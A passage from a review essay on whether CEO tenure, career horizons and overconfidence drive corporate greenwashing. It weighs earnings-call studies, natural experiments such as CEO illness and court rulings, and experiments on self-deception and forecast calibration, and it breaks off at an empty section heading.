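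But it signalled the CEO's ability, not the company's environmental performance. A well-run company can produce both high profits and an overly flattering environmental report. The stronger results at companies with more press and analyst attention are also hard to interpret. That attention raises the risk of exposure, which should keep CEOs honest, but it also raises the reward for looking good.

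Earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts, provide better evidence of talk that doesn't reflect conduct. In *Overselling corporate social responsibility*, Attig, Rahaman and Al Zaman found that companies promote their social responsibility more in the calls around the turn of the year. The increase had no apparent relation to the companies' past, current or later conduct. Lasting traits of the CEO couldn't explain it either, and tenure can't explain much of it, since a CEO has served only three months longer in the fourth quarter than in the third. The study gives no reason to think that new CEOs engage in more of this talk.

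A separate question is whether exaggeration is beneficial. He, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Greenwashing*, using earnings calls from 4,060 American companies between 2007 and 2021. They trained a language model to find sentences in which executives spoke positively about their own company's environmental record or plans. They then scored each company by adding its percentile rank for the amount of such talk to its percentile rank for the number of environmental incidents reported in the media and elsewhere. A company at the 80th percentile for talk and the 70th for incidents would score 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A company with no such talk scores zero, however many incidents it has.

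The incident data exclude companies' own disclosures, which is a big advantage over ratings. But the score partly measures how much executives talk about the environment, and He and colleagues acknowledge that talk influences it more than incidents do. If a company with no incidents ranks near zero for incidents, it scores about 0.8 when it is at the 80th percentile for talk, well above a polluter that says nothing.

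The study's checks give some reassurance about its scores. Companies with higher scores went on to have more incidents, more enforcement actions by the Environmental Protection Agency and higher carbon emissions, and they did not produce significantly more green patents. These later results matter for judging statements about the future. *Corporate Greenwashing, Firm Performance, and CEO Incentives* (2024), an earlier version of the study, points out that a company with a poor record can announce ambitious plans without greenwashing if it then changes its behaviour. On average, the companies with high scores don't seem to have done so.

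Rating agencies nevertheless gave these companies better environmental scores the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in greenwashing was associated with a rise of about 2.5 points out of 100 in the rating from Refinitiv, one of the three agencies examined. This counts against the idea that environmental claims are honest signals, because polluters that talk well seem to get some of the benefit in their ratings.

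The same increase in greenwashing was associated with a 0.09% lower share price over the five days after the call, or $9 million for a company worth $10 billion. Investors may have recognized that the claims were exaggerated, or executives may talk more about the environment when they have little good news about the business. He et al. controlled for earnings surprises, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of bad news.

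### Greenwashing and job security

If overstating environmental claims helps CEOs keep their jobs, then greenwashing and tenure affect each other. A study by He and colleagues compared each company's greenwashing score with whether it forced out its CEO in the following year. It found no link over the whole period, but after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, companies with a score one standard deviation higher were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to force out their CEO.

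There was also weaker evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that greenwashing protected CEOs from dismissal when their companies were less profitable than their industry. That would be worrying for shareholders, since environmental claims shouldn't affect whether a board replaces a failing CEO. The dismissal records end in 2019, so all the findings for the period after the Paris Agreement rest on a few years of data.

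The order of events doesn't prove that greenwashing helped CEOs keep their jobs. A board that cares about the environment may both encourage green talk and be patient with its CEO. A CEO who already feels secure may also spend more of an earnings call on the environment, because nobody is pressing for an explanation of the results. The February 2024 version of the study says that greenwashing "significantly decreases" the likelihood of forced turnover. The July version calls the relation an association and says that the study can't establish causality.

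It also isn't clear that boards reward exaggeration itself. Chen and colleagues found that CEOs whose firms had better CSR performance early in their tenure were less likely to leave, and Long Chen's team linked fuller disclosure to longer tenures, higher pay and more invitations to speak at big conferences. Good conduct, fuller disclosure and greenwashing all seem to be associated with job security. The simplest explanation may be that boards like CEOs who appear to be doing something about the environment and don't look very closely at what those CEOs are doing.

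The finding raises a problem for every study that compares new CEOs with long-serving ones. If greenwashers are less likely to lose their jobs, they will make up a growing share of the CEOs who remain, even if nobody's behaviour changes with experience. But the effect here is probably too small to matter much. If a group starts with 100 CEOs who greenwash and 100 who don't, and 13% of the greenwashers and 14% of the others leave each year, about 25 greenwashers and 22 others will remain after ten years. The greenwashers' share will have risen from 50% to 53%. Judging by the results after 2015, even that one-point gap in departure rates would require a difference of about three standard deviations in greenwashing.

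This kind of survival also can't explain why long-serving CEOs disclose less. If disclosure helps CEOs keep their jobs, those who disclose a lot should be more common among long-serving CEOs, so disclosure may fall a little more steeply over a CEO's time in office than it appears to. But survival could contribute to the rise with tenure in the British data.

A different kind of reverse causation is a bigger problem for the disclosure results. A company that has just had an oil spill may replace its CEO and publish a much longer environmental report. The new CEO would then appear to have caused the longer report, when the spill caused both the report and the change of CEO. Comparing CEO changes that followed a scandal with ordinary retirements would help show how often this happens.

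He and colleagues also found that younger and newer CEOs were more likely to be forced out. New CEOs therefore have more to gain from anything that makes dismissal less likely, including greenwashing. But the study used tenure only as a control and didn't test whether new CEOs greenwash more. Anyone with the same data could run that test, which would be more informative than another study of how much new CEOs disclose.

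### Age, generation and tenure

Two CEOs can behave differently because they differ in age, generation or tenure. Le and colleagues suggest that younger CEOs' plants may emit less because these CEOs grew up more aware of climate change, or because they have longer careers to protect. If the reason is awareness, today's 45-year-olds should still run cleaner plants when they are 65. If it is career concerns, they should lose interest in cutting emissions as they age, and the next group of 45-year-olds should run the cleanest plants.

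The table shows which explanations a researcher can separate by comparing different CEOs. Ruth has served for ten years and Frank has just started.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Frank in 2026 | Age, generation, tenure | Year |
| Ruth and a new CEO of 45 in 2026 | Tenure | Age, generation, year |
| Frank and a new CEO of 45 in 2026 | Age, generation | Tenure, year |
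| New CEOs of 45 in 2006 and 2026 | Generation, year | Age, tenure |
| Ruth in 2026 and in 2036 | Age, tenure, year | Generation |

Researchers can isolate the effect of tenure by comparing CEOs of the same age in the same year. Even then, Ruth became a CEO at 35 and the newcomer at 45, and people who become CEOs as young as Ruth did may be unusual. The effect of age is harder to isolate, because a person's age is the year minus their year of birth. To separate age from generation, researchers have to make an assumption about how the passing years affect everyone, such as that all companies became greener at the same steady rate.

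Le and colleagues tried to account for other causes by using consumer prices in the year of a CEO's birth as an instrument for the CEO's age. Prices generally rise over time, so this instrument closely tracks birth year and can't separate the effect of age from that of generation. It also doesn't address the possibility that cleaner companies may prefer younger CEOs, since a company that chooses a younger CEO also chooses one born when prices were higher.

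Their other test is more useful. Non-compete agreements stop executives from leaving for a rival, and the difference in emissions between firms with younger and older CEOs was larger where these agreements were easier to enforce. Le and colleagues argue that young CEOs who can't easily move elsewhere worry more about their current job and so work harder to cut emissions. A difference in upbringing wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But career concerns could also have explained the opposite result, because CEOs have less reason to impress employers they aren't allowed to work for.

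Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz found no significant effect of a CEO's generation on environmental management. This is slight evidence against the awareness explanation, at least in Britain, although they measured policies and ratings, not emissions. Cabreros and colleagues controlled for many company and board features but not for the CEO's tenure. Part of the hump they found could therefore come from time in the job, because a 45-year-old CEO has usually had less time than a 55-year-old to build up an environmental programme.

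More data of the same kind won't fully solve this. It would help to find events that suddenly change how long CEOs expect to stay without changing their age, such as a serious illness or a law that makes them harder to dismiss.

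## Natural experiments on executives' time horizons and discretion

A company's plans can also determine who runs it. Suppose a steel company decides to replace its coal furnaces over the next 15 years. Its board will probably want a CEO young enough to stay until the work is finished, and may hire a 45-year-old. A researcher would later find that the CEO's long career horizon coincided with a large fall in emissions, even though the board had decided on the new furnaces before hiring her. Controlling for the company's size and profits wouldn't help, because the data wouldn't include the plan. The correlations between short horizons and greenwashing in China, or between CEOs' ages and emissions in America, could partly reflect such hiring decisions.

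Boards may also select for overconfidence. In the theoretical model of *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, a board acting in shareholders' interests is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, but fires CEOs who are excessively overconfident or excessively timid. If real boards do this, overconfident CEOs won't be spread randomly across companies.

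Natural experiments can help with this problem. Researchers look for an event the company didn't choose, such as an illness or a new law, that changed the time horizon or discretion of some CEOs but not others.

### Do CEOs have a style of their own?

If CEOs have personal styles, a company's policies should shift unusually far when one CEO replaces another. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found no abnormal variation in policies after departures that the company hadn't chosen, but large changes after other departures. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), an earlier version of the study, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and examined CEOs who left because of death, health problems or, in some tests, natural retirement. It found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures.

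The changes after chosen departures were larger where the board probably had more candidates. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that style matters, but that boards know a candidate's style when they hire. On this view, the steel company's new CEO helps to replace the furnaces, and the board hired her for that reason.

The results after deaths and illnesses don't prove that style is unimportant. A board that was happy with its late CEO can look for a similar successor, and policy will then barely change. Fee and colleagues also studied financial policies, over which CEOs may have less discretion than over corporate social responsibility (CSR). Wernicke and colleagues studied CSR scores after similar departures and still attributed about 27% of the variance to the CEO.

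Schoar and Zuo give some reason to think that a CEO's personal style affects company decisions. They found that CEOs who started their careers in a recession invested and borrowed less than others. People don't choose the state of the economy when they start work, so the recession plausibly shaped these CEOs. But cautious companies may still prefer to hire cautious CEOs, in which case the companies might have invested and borrowed less anyway.

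### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences or a variant of it. The invented CSR ratings in this example are out of 100.

| Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO became seriously ill | 50 | 47 | −3 |
| Similar companies with healthy CEOs | 52 | 56 | +4 |

In the first row, ratings fell by 3 points after the CEOs became ill, while ratings elsewhere rose by 4. The first group would probably have gained 4 points too if its CEOs had stayed healthy, so the estimated effect of the illnesses is −3 − 4 = −7 points, rather than −3. Comparing changes also removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as the 2-point gap at the start.

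The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the illnesses. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

### Illness and bereavement

Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, ran more than 70,000 searches to find American CEOs who had become seriously ill, or whose close relatives had become ill or died. They studied 60 cases in which the CEO stayed in the job for a while afterwards. These CEOs tended to leave sooner than others, so the events shortened their horizons. An advantage of the design is that the same person runs the company before and after the event. The board may not know that anything has changed. Sergio Marchionne, the head of Fiat Chrysler, was treated for cancer for more than a year before he died in 2018, and the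 company learned the details only afterwards.

Relative to similar companies, those with affected CEOs cut research spending by 0.75% of assets and capital spending by 1.84% of assets. Before the shock, they had been spending 6.52% of assets on research and 3.10% on capital. This fits the horizon problem, but profits and share prices improved, which suggests that some of the spending they cut had been wasteful. An ill or grieving CEO may also have less energy for new projects.

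Shackleton, Yao and Zuo (2024), in *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon*, applied the same kind of event to CSR. They started with a measure of how far ahead company insiders, mainly managers and directors, look when they trade their own company's shares. For each year in which an insider traded, the researchers calculated

(shares bought − shares sold) / (shares bought + shares sold)

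then averaged the results over the past ten years and dropped any minus sign. An insider who only sold in each of four years scores 1. One who only bought in two years and only sold in the other two scores 0. The idea is that people who keep switching are trying to profit from short-term news, while steady buyers and steady sellers are not.

This measure isn't the same as career horizon, because a 64-year-old who sells some shares every year to prepare for retirement would also score 1. More than half of the observations had that maximum score, so the measure mostly separates people who sometimes switched from people who never did.

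The study covered 9,449 insiders at 2,095 American companies from 1996 to 2015. Its CSR score, built from KLD ratings, runs from −5 to +5 and includes the treatment of employees and communities as well as the environment. Companies whose CEOs scored 1 for steady trading had CSR scores 0.086 higher than those whose CEOs scored 0, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. For insiders in general, the difference was 0.026 and was not significant in the first half of the period.

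That general difference came almost entirely from fewer black marks for bad conduct, not more credit for good conduct. Shackleton and colleagues argue that insiders who only wanted a socially friendly image would have earned more credit for good conduct instead. This is indirect evidence that steady traders' companies really behaved better, though the ratings are based partly on what companies disclose.

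To test for causation, Shackleton and colleagues asked whether illness and bereavement weakened the link between steady trading and CSR. A CEO who becomes seriously ill may stop planning so far ahead, and a long record of steady trading should then no longer predict good CSR. The link did weaken, but only 15 events matched their data, and the result for CEOs alone was significant only at the 10% level.

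The result was statistically stronger when the sample included all insiders at the affected companies, but this counts each company's single CSR score once for every insider. The calculation adjusts for repeated observations of the same person but not for colleagues sharing a score, so it probably makes the result look more certain than 15 events can justify.

The test also doesn't show that an illness lowers CSR in general. In the estimates for CEOs, the score falls by 0.19 after a shock if the CEO had always traded in one direction (0.346 − 0.537 = −0.191), but rises by 0.346 if the CEO had switched evenly between buying and selling. There is no obvious reason why a bereavement would improve CSR at companies run by short-term traders. The estimated rise was not significant, so it may be noise, but the size of the fall is then uncertain too, because it is calculated from the same estimate.

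### Court rulings on outside jobs

Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, American courts can stop employees who know trade secrets from joining a rival, on the grounds that they would inevitably reveal them. Courts in different states adopted or rejected the doctrine at different times, which gives researchers a second natural experiment. Shackleton and colleagues reason that when a state rejects it, executives can find other jobs more easily, so they worry less about losing their current one and can think further ahead. After such rulings, the CSR gap between steady traders and switchers widened by 0.055, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap narrowed where courts adopted the doctrine.

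Shackleton and colleagues admit that these rulings may not be an ideal experiment, because they affect engineers as well as executives. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2019) found that CSR makes knowledgeable employees less likely to join a rival, and less likely to reveal secrets if they do. A company that can no longer rely on the courts to prevent this therefore has reason to improve its CSR even if its CEO's horizon hasn't changed.

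Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, used the same doctrine to study pollution. Toxic emissions from a company's facilities rose after courts in its home state adopted the doctrine. The increase was particularly large where the CEO was at serious risk of dismissal, and it was associated with better financial results. CEOs worried about their jobs may have cut spending on pollution control to improve profits.

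But Le and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from non-compete agreements, arguing that young CEOs work harder to cut emissions when they can't leave. Both arguments assume the CEO is anxious to keep the job, but they differ over whether profits or cleaner plants would impress the board more.

The illnesses and the rulings also seem to be different kinds of shock. A serious illness should weaken a CEO's career concerns because it leaves less of a career ahead to protect, while a ruling that blocks outside jobs should strengthen them because it makes the current job more valuable.

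Shackleton and colleagues did not use either shock to study pollution and violations, so those results are correlations. When insiders' trading was one standard deviation steadier, toxic releases were roughly 16% lower the following year. The difference came from releases at companies' own sites, not from waste they sent elsewhere. Companies with steadier traders were also less likely to break environmental, employment or workplace safety rules in the next year, but the difference was not significant in the second or third year. Among companies with violations, those whose insiders scored 1 rather than 0 paid about $3.2 million less in penalties the next year, though this was significant only at the 10% level.

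### The risk of dismissal

*CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance* (Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, covers CEOs at risk of losing their jobs at 957 American companies from 2002 to 2019. Dismissal risk was not random. Cornelli and colleagues estimated it from past dismissals, using share returns, the volatility of the company and its industry, and the CEO's age, tenure and power. The average risk was about 2% a year.

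When the risk was one standard deviation higher (about 3 percentage points), the company's environmental score was about 1.1 points lower on a 100-point scale, and its environmental innovation score was about 1.5 points lower. When each company was compared only with itself over time, the difference in the environmental score shrank to about 0.6 points, based on the reported coefficient. Bonuses tied to environmental or social targets made little difference to the fall in the overall score.

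When CEOs' risk of dismissal rose, emissions from their companies' own operations, relative to sales, didn't change, but emissions from purchased energy, suppliers and customers rose by about 4%. Cornelli and colleagues suspect that threatened CEOs save money by outsourcing polluting work. This result is about conduct, but the conduct could easily lead to misleading claims, because such a company could accurately report that its own emissions had not increased.

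But turbulent industries have more dismissals and less money for clean technology. An airline facing a slump may cancel its research into new fuels whether or not its CEO fears the board. Cornelli and colleagues try to show that short-term thinking is responsible, measuring it by how often executives mention the short term in earnings calls. Adjusting for this reduced the link between dismissal risk and the overall score by about 90%. However, their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation difference in such talk changes the score by only about 0.05 points out of 100. They also dropped the controls for share returns and CEO characteristics from the adjusted model, which seems a likelier reason for the reduction.

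### Overconfident CEOs after Sarbanes-Oxley

A law can reduce confident CEOs' freedom without altering their confidence, which researchers can't change. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules required American listed companies to have more independent boards and audit committees. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) uses these reforms to test whether independent directors improve overconfident CEOs' decisions.

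A 2014 draft of the study, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, measures confidence by the options that CEOs could have cashed in but kept. If the shares trade at $50 and cashing in would bring an average of $15 per option, the CEO scores 15/50, or 0.3. Before the reforms, more confident CEOs spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industry. Afterwards this link was about three quarters weaker. The more confident CEOs' companies also became less risky, paid higher dividends and made better acquisitions.

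The reforms followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, which makes their effect harder to isolate. CEOs with very valuable options in the late 1990s often ran companies whose shares had soared, and many of these companies would have cut investment even without the reforms. But the changes didn't appear at companies that already met the new requirements, which is good evidence that independent directors made a difference. Pryshchepa, in *Disciplining entrenched managers through corporate governance reform*, found that companies with entrenched managers made more risky investments after the same reforms and that these investments added value, so the reforms didn't simply make every company more cautious.

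None of this concerns the environment. Lower capital spending might mean fewer wasteful factories or fewer clean ones. In the closest environmental study, Su and Sauerwald found that overconfidence was less strongly linked to decoupling where directors had CSR expertise and a financial stake. Testing this with the 2002 reforms would be difficult because few companies published sustainability reports at the time.

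### Effects on claims

Natural experiments on what executives say are much rarer, and the best ones are about financial news. Aktas and colleagues found that CEOs whose horizons had shortened did not manipulate earnings any more than before. This is evidence against the idea that a short horizon makes people less truthful. However, the study covered only 60 cases and could have missed a modest effect, and auditors check earnings more closely than green claims.

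Stronger career concerns seem to affect disclosure. Ali, Li and Zhang (2018), in *Managers’ Career Concerns and Asymmetric Disclosure of Bad Versus Good News*, found that companies held back more bad news relative to good news after courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. An earlier version, *Restrictions on Managers’ Outside Employment Opportunities and Asymmetric Disclosure*, reports a weaker effect at companies with more institutional investors and analysts. Kang, Kim and Kim found that toxic emissions rose after the same rulings. If companies also held back more bad news about pollution, both the withholding and the higher emissions would have widened the gap between their environmental claims and their conduct.

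The closest evidence on how overconfidence affects executives' claims comes from lawsuits. In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with overconfident executives, and that the risk fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. These suits can arise from misleading disclosures, but also from other reckless conduct.

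Two studies apply difference-in-differences to environmental or social claims themselves, but neither relies on a change in the executive's situation. Robinson (2020) used the British Companies Act of 2013 to test a model in which companies exaggerate their CSR less when a later measurement, for example of their greenhouse gas emissions, might contradict them. Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera (2024) found that 771 American companies adopted 24% more voluntary emission targets after events that damaged their reputations, even events unrelated to the environment, but that the new targets were less ambitious. A company that sets a modest target after a bribery scandal may be trying to distract people, but it may still meet the target.

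## Do overconfident people believe what they overstate?

People who overstate often believe at least part of what they say, and wanting to persuade others seems to be one reason they believe it. It is therefore hard to tell delusion from deception, because an executive with a motive to mislead investors may also mislead himself. The best evidence comes from experiments with students and debaters, whom researchers can pay to reveal what they privately think. CEOs' private beliefs are harder to measure, because they have little reason to tell a researcher what they really think of, say, their company's net-zero pledge.

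### Confidence before persuasion

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, because confidence is hard to fake. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this on 288 people in Munich, who took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had done well on the test. Before anyone met an employer, all 288 privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group.

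Those who expected to persuade employers put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the control group. The correct average is 50%, so both groups were overconfident, by about 12 and 8 points. The difference between them was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant without one person in the control group who gave an estimate of 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

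Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly. After they stated their chance of being in the top two, the computer drew a random percentage. If it was higher than their own figure, they played a lottery with that chance of winning €3. Otherwise they won the €3 only if they really were in the top two. If someone thinks her chance is 60% but says 75%, and the computer draws 70%, she misses a 70% chance of winning and is left with one she believes is 60%. A person who enjoys feeling clever might accept that risk when €3 is at stake, but this doesn't explain why people who were about to meet employers gave higher figures.

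To test whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele varied it at random by showing each contestant a coloured ball that hinted at whether they were in the top two. For people in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black, and for the others only 5 were, so one person in four could expect a misleading hint. Someone who had put their chance of being in the top two at 60% should raise it to 82% after a black ball and lower it to 33% after a red one. Two people with the same score could therefore go into their interviews with very different beliefs because of luck.

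Each contestant then told an employer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. Every extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points. Most of this effect remained after controlling for the number the contestant stated, so employers seem to have responded to people's manner as well as their words. But the prospect of persuading someone had raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, which would raise an employer's estimate by only 1 or 2 points.

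People may become overconfident partly by choosing what to find out. In an experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), participants who could gather information about their performance searched in ways likely to bring good news. A CEO about to announce a climate target could do the same by consulting only the engineers who like the plan.

### Arguing for an assigned side

A CEO defending a climate plan has to persuade people that the plan will work, not that he is clever. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied a closer case at four international debating competitions. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions on subjects such as immigration and climate engineering. The organizers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against each motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters privately estimated how likely certain facts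 were to be true, and how likely the side supporting the motion was to win most of the other debates on it.

Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same answers about the facts. After preparing, those supporting the motion gave facts that favored it a probability 7.2 points higher than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. Because sides were assigned at random, preparing to argue must have caused these gaps. Correlations between CEOs' traits and their companies' claims can't establish causation in this way.

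An hour of listening to the other side didn't close the gaps between the two sides' beliefs, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but just as much about which side would win. The competitions' judges predicted the bias and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so the debating community evidently knows about the bias but still shows it.

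Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one related to the motion. Before the debate, their assigned side had no significant effect on the split, perhaps partly because online participants rushed the question. If the result is real, people can talk themselves into a belief without becoming more willing to spend money on it. A CEO who did this would sincerely believe in the company's climate plan and still underfund it.

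These effects are much too small to explain a wildly unrealistic pledge, since the overconfident executive in the earlier model underestimated the chance of failure by 40 percentage points. But the debaters had only 15 minutes to persuade themselves, while a CEO may defend the same plan for ten years. Schwardmann and colleagues found that about 80% of the factual bias measured just after the debates remained the next day. Nobody has tested whether the bias grows with years of repetition.

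### How to score calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) measures the calibration of American finance chiefs, who were asked every quarter from 2001 to 2011 to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two figures form an 80% range, and the score is the share of ranges that contain the actual return.

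| Actual return | If well calibrated | Finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 10% | 30.5% |
| Inside the range | 80% | 36.3% |
| Above the range | 10% | 33.2% |

The finance chiefs' ranges for market returns were far too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would be 42.2 points wide. Actual returns fell above and below the ranges about equally often, which is a sign of overprecision rather than optimism. On average, the finance chiefs expected a lower return (5.8%) than the market had historically produced (8.4%).

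The 13,346 forecasts are weaker evidence than 13,346 independent forecasts would be, because everyone surveyed in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and one crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong together. But even after an adjustment for overlapping periods, the result was more than five standard errors from 80%. The low response rate is a bigger worry. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited to each survey replied, although Ben-David and colleagues found no evidence that miscalibrated finance chiefs were more likely to reply.

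Finance chiefs had nothing to gain by misleading academics about the stock market, so these beliefs were probably sincere. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, and their ranges for emissions may well be too narrow too. Such overprecision wouldn't necessarily lead them to promise too much, since it can also make an executive warier of an ambitious target.

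The score for ranges has a loophole. A forecaster could give an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time, and would seem perfectly calibrated. The debating experiments asked for single probabilities instead and used a quadratic score:

chance of winning the prize = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who believes a statement is 60% likely to be true, and says so, expects a 76% chance of winning. If she says 90% instead, she expects a 67% chance.

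Answering 50% to every question guarantees a 75% chance. The debaters had only about a 65% chance, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. The judges had no side to defend and still reached only 69%, so people can evidently be too certain without wanting to persuade anyone.

Feedback reduces overprecision only a little. According to *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges after unexpected market returns, but not by enough. A CEO gets even less feedback on a distant pledge, but a longer horizon alone doesn't necessarily make overprecision worse. The finance chiefs' ranges for average yearly returns over ten years were 9.4 percentage points wide, not far short of the historical range of 12.4.

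Older finance chiefs were more overprecise in their ten-year forecasts. This complicates the research on career horizon, because an older executive who overstates a distant goal may be too sure of the future rather than indifferent to what happens after retirement.

### From optimism to misstatement

An executive can also start out believing a claim and keep making it after they stop believing it. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of misstating their accounts. They classed 13 cases, including Enron and Tyco, as fraud because the main motive was personal gain and the SEC made executives give money back.

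The other 36 cases seem to have begun with optimism. Some executives may have made an honest accounting judgement that turned out to be too optimistic, while others may have knowingly overstated the figures slightly, expecting next year's profits to cover the difference.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, but its CEO expects growth and reports $105 million by counting $5 million of next year's profit early. If the growth doesn't come, the next year starts $5 million short, so to report $105 million again he has to borrow $10 million from the year after, and then $15 million the year after that. By then he can hardly believe the accounts, even if he believed them at first. In the real cases, the median misstatement grew by 18% in the second year and by another 26% in the third, although few cases lasted that long.

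Underlying profits fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies in the first year, but they also fell by 31% at similar companies that the SEC did not accuse, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the misreporting. The misreporting companies had expanded their workforces by 28% the year before, compared with 11% at the others. Hiring is expensive, so this suggests that their executives really expected growth.

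The evidence that these executives were overconfident people is weaker. They received smaller bonuses than their counterparts, which some economic models predict for mildly overconfident managers, but they didn't differ in age or sex. They also had shorter tenures, the opposite of what Schrand and Zechman expected. In a separate sample of 92 computer companies, those with more overconfident CEOs were more likely to face SEC action. But only eight companies faced it, and the overconfidence scores relied on signs such as the size of the CEO's photograph in the annual report, which other researchers had used to measure narcissism.

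The SEC cases also leave out executives whose optimism proved right. An executive who slightly overstated the figures and then got the expected growth would probably never have attracted the SEC's attention. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often a small, hopeful exaggeration turns into a large, deliberate one.

Environmental pledges put less pressure on executives to escalate their exaggerations than financial accounts do. Profit that a company counts early is missing from the next year's accounts, but a company that exaggerates its progress towards a 2040 target may not have to make up the difference for years, so its CEO can stay sincerely optimistic for longer. Annual emissions figures are more like accounts, because readers compare each year's figure with the last.

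### Deceptive letters and green tweets

Hofmann and Zacherl's study of German companies on Twitter concerns environmental claims, and it suggests deception more than sincere optimism. They looked in CEOs' letters to shareholders for four features that earlier research had linked with deceptive executives: frequent appeals to general knowledge, many extremely positive words, few references to shareholder value and few words expressing anxiety. They gave each letter one or two points for each feature, depending on which half of the sample it fell into. They then classed CEOs in the top third for total points as deceptive and those in the bottom third as truthful.

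A sincere but overconfident CEO would also use many extremely positive words and few anxious ones, which alone would bring the score to at least 6 out of 8. Some of the "deceptive" CEOs may therefore have believed everything they wrote. An alternative word list counts negative emotion as a sign of deception, and an optimist should show less of it. That list produced a similar pattern of tweets, so sincere overconfidence is less likely to explain the results.

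The link between emissions and green tweets was very small. When emissions growth was one standard deviation higher, or about 168 percentage points, companies with deceptive CEOs posted almost one more green tweet a month and those with truthful CEOs posted about two fewer. The standard deviation was so large because a few companies had very large increases, while the median company's emissions fell by 2%. When Hofmann and Zacherl controlled for lasting differences between companies, the increase in tweets under deceptive CEOs was no longer significant, but the difference between the two groups remained. The study is therefore better evidence that truthful CEOs' companies post fewer green tweets when emissions rise than that deceptive CEOs' companies post more.

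Audiences may partly recognize that these tweets are misleading. For companies with deceptive CEOs, an increase of one standard deviation in green tweets was associated with a 0.2% lower share price over three days, or €20 million for a company worth €10 billion. For companies with truthful CEOs, the same increase was associated with a negligible 0.006% rise. More green tweets were also associated with worse changes in environmental ratings under deceptive CEOs, but not under truthful ones.

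The reaction of investors is less certain than the pattern of tweets, because with the alternative word list the fall in share price was at most a quarter as large and hard to distinguish from zero. The ratings result also seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that American companies with more greenwashing later received better scores from Refinitiv, whose ratings Hofmann and Zacherl also used. He and colleagues didn't separate deceptive CEOs from truthful ones, so both results could be right, but it would be unwise to rely on raters to notice exaggeration.

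### Comparing private beliefs with public claims

The experiments and the finance survey measured private beliefs, but not beliefs about companies' environmental progress. Hofmann and Zacherl measured CEOs' environmental claims, but could only guess from the wording whether the CEOs believed them. Su and Sauerwald's finding that reports were overly optimistic under overconfident CEOs has the same limitation.

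Researchers could test sincerity more directly by asking executives in an anonymous survey for the range they are 80% sure their own company's emission cuts will fall within, then comparing that range with the public target. In these invented examples, each company promises a 40% cut within three years and achieves 20%.

| Executive's private 80% range | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 35% to 45% | Sincere but overconfident |
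| 15% to 45% | Knew the target was a gamble |
| 10% to 25% | Knowingly overstated |

One executive's miss could still be bad luck, so the test would need many companies. The debaters' beliefs shifted within 15 minutes of learning which side they had to defend, so an executive who started with the third answer may sincerely give the first after a year of promoting a target. Researchers could check for this by asking both before the announcement and a year later.

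## What happens to environmental pledges that outlast the CEO

A CEO who pledges net zero by 2050 will almost certainly have left the job by then, so critics often suspect that such pledges are too easy to make. In *Corporate net-zero climate goals*, for example, Guay, a campaigner at the Sunrise Project, notes that CEOs of S&P 500 companies serve seven years on average and expects that most of those making the pledges "won't be around to see them through". Most of their directors won't be either, since the average director serves eight years.

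It is hard to dispute that CEOs often leave before their environmental pledges come due. But this matters only if a CEO who stayed until the deadline would suffer for missing it, and companies seem to suffer very little for missing their targets. It is evidence of CEOs' motives only if those about to leave choose later deadlines than the rest, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

### How many CEOs a pledge outlasts

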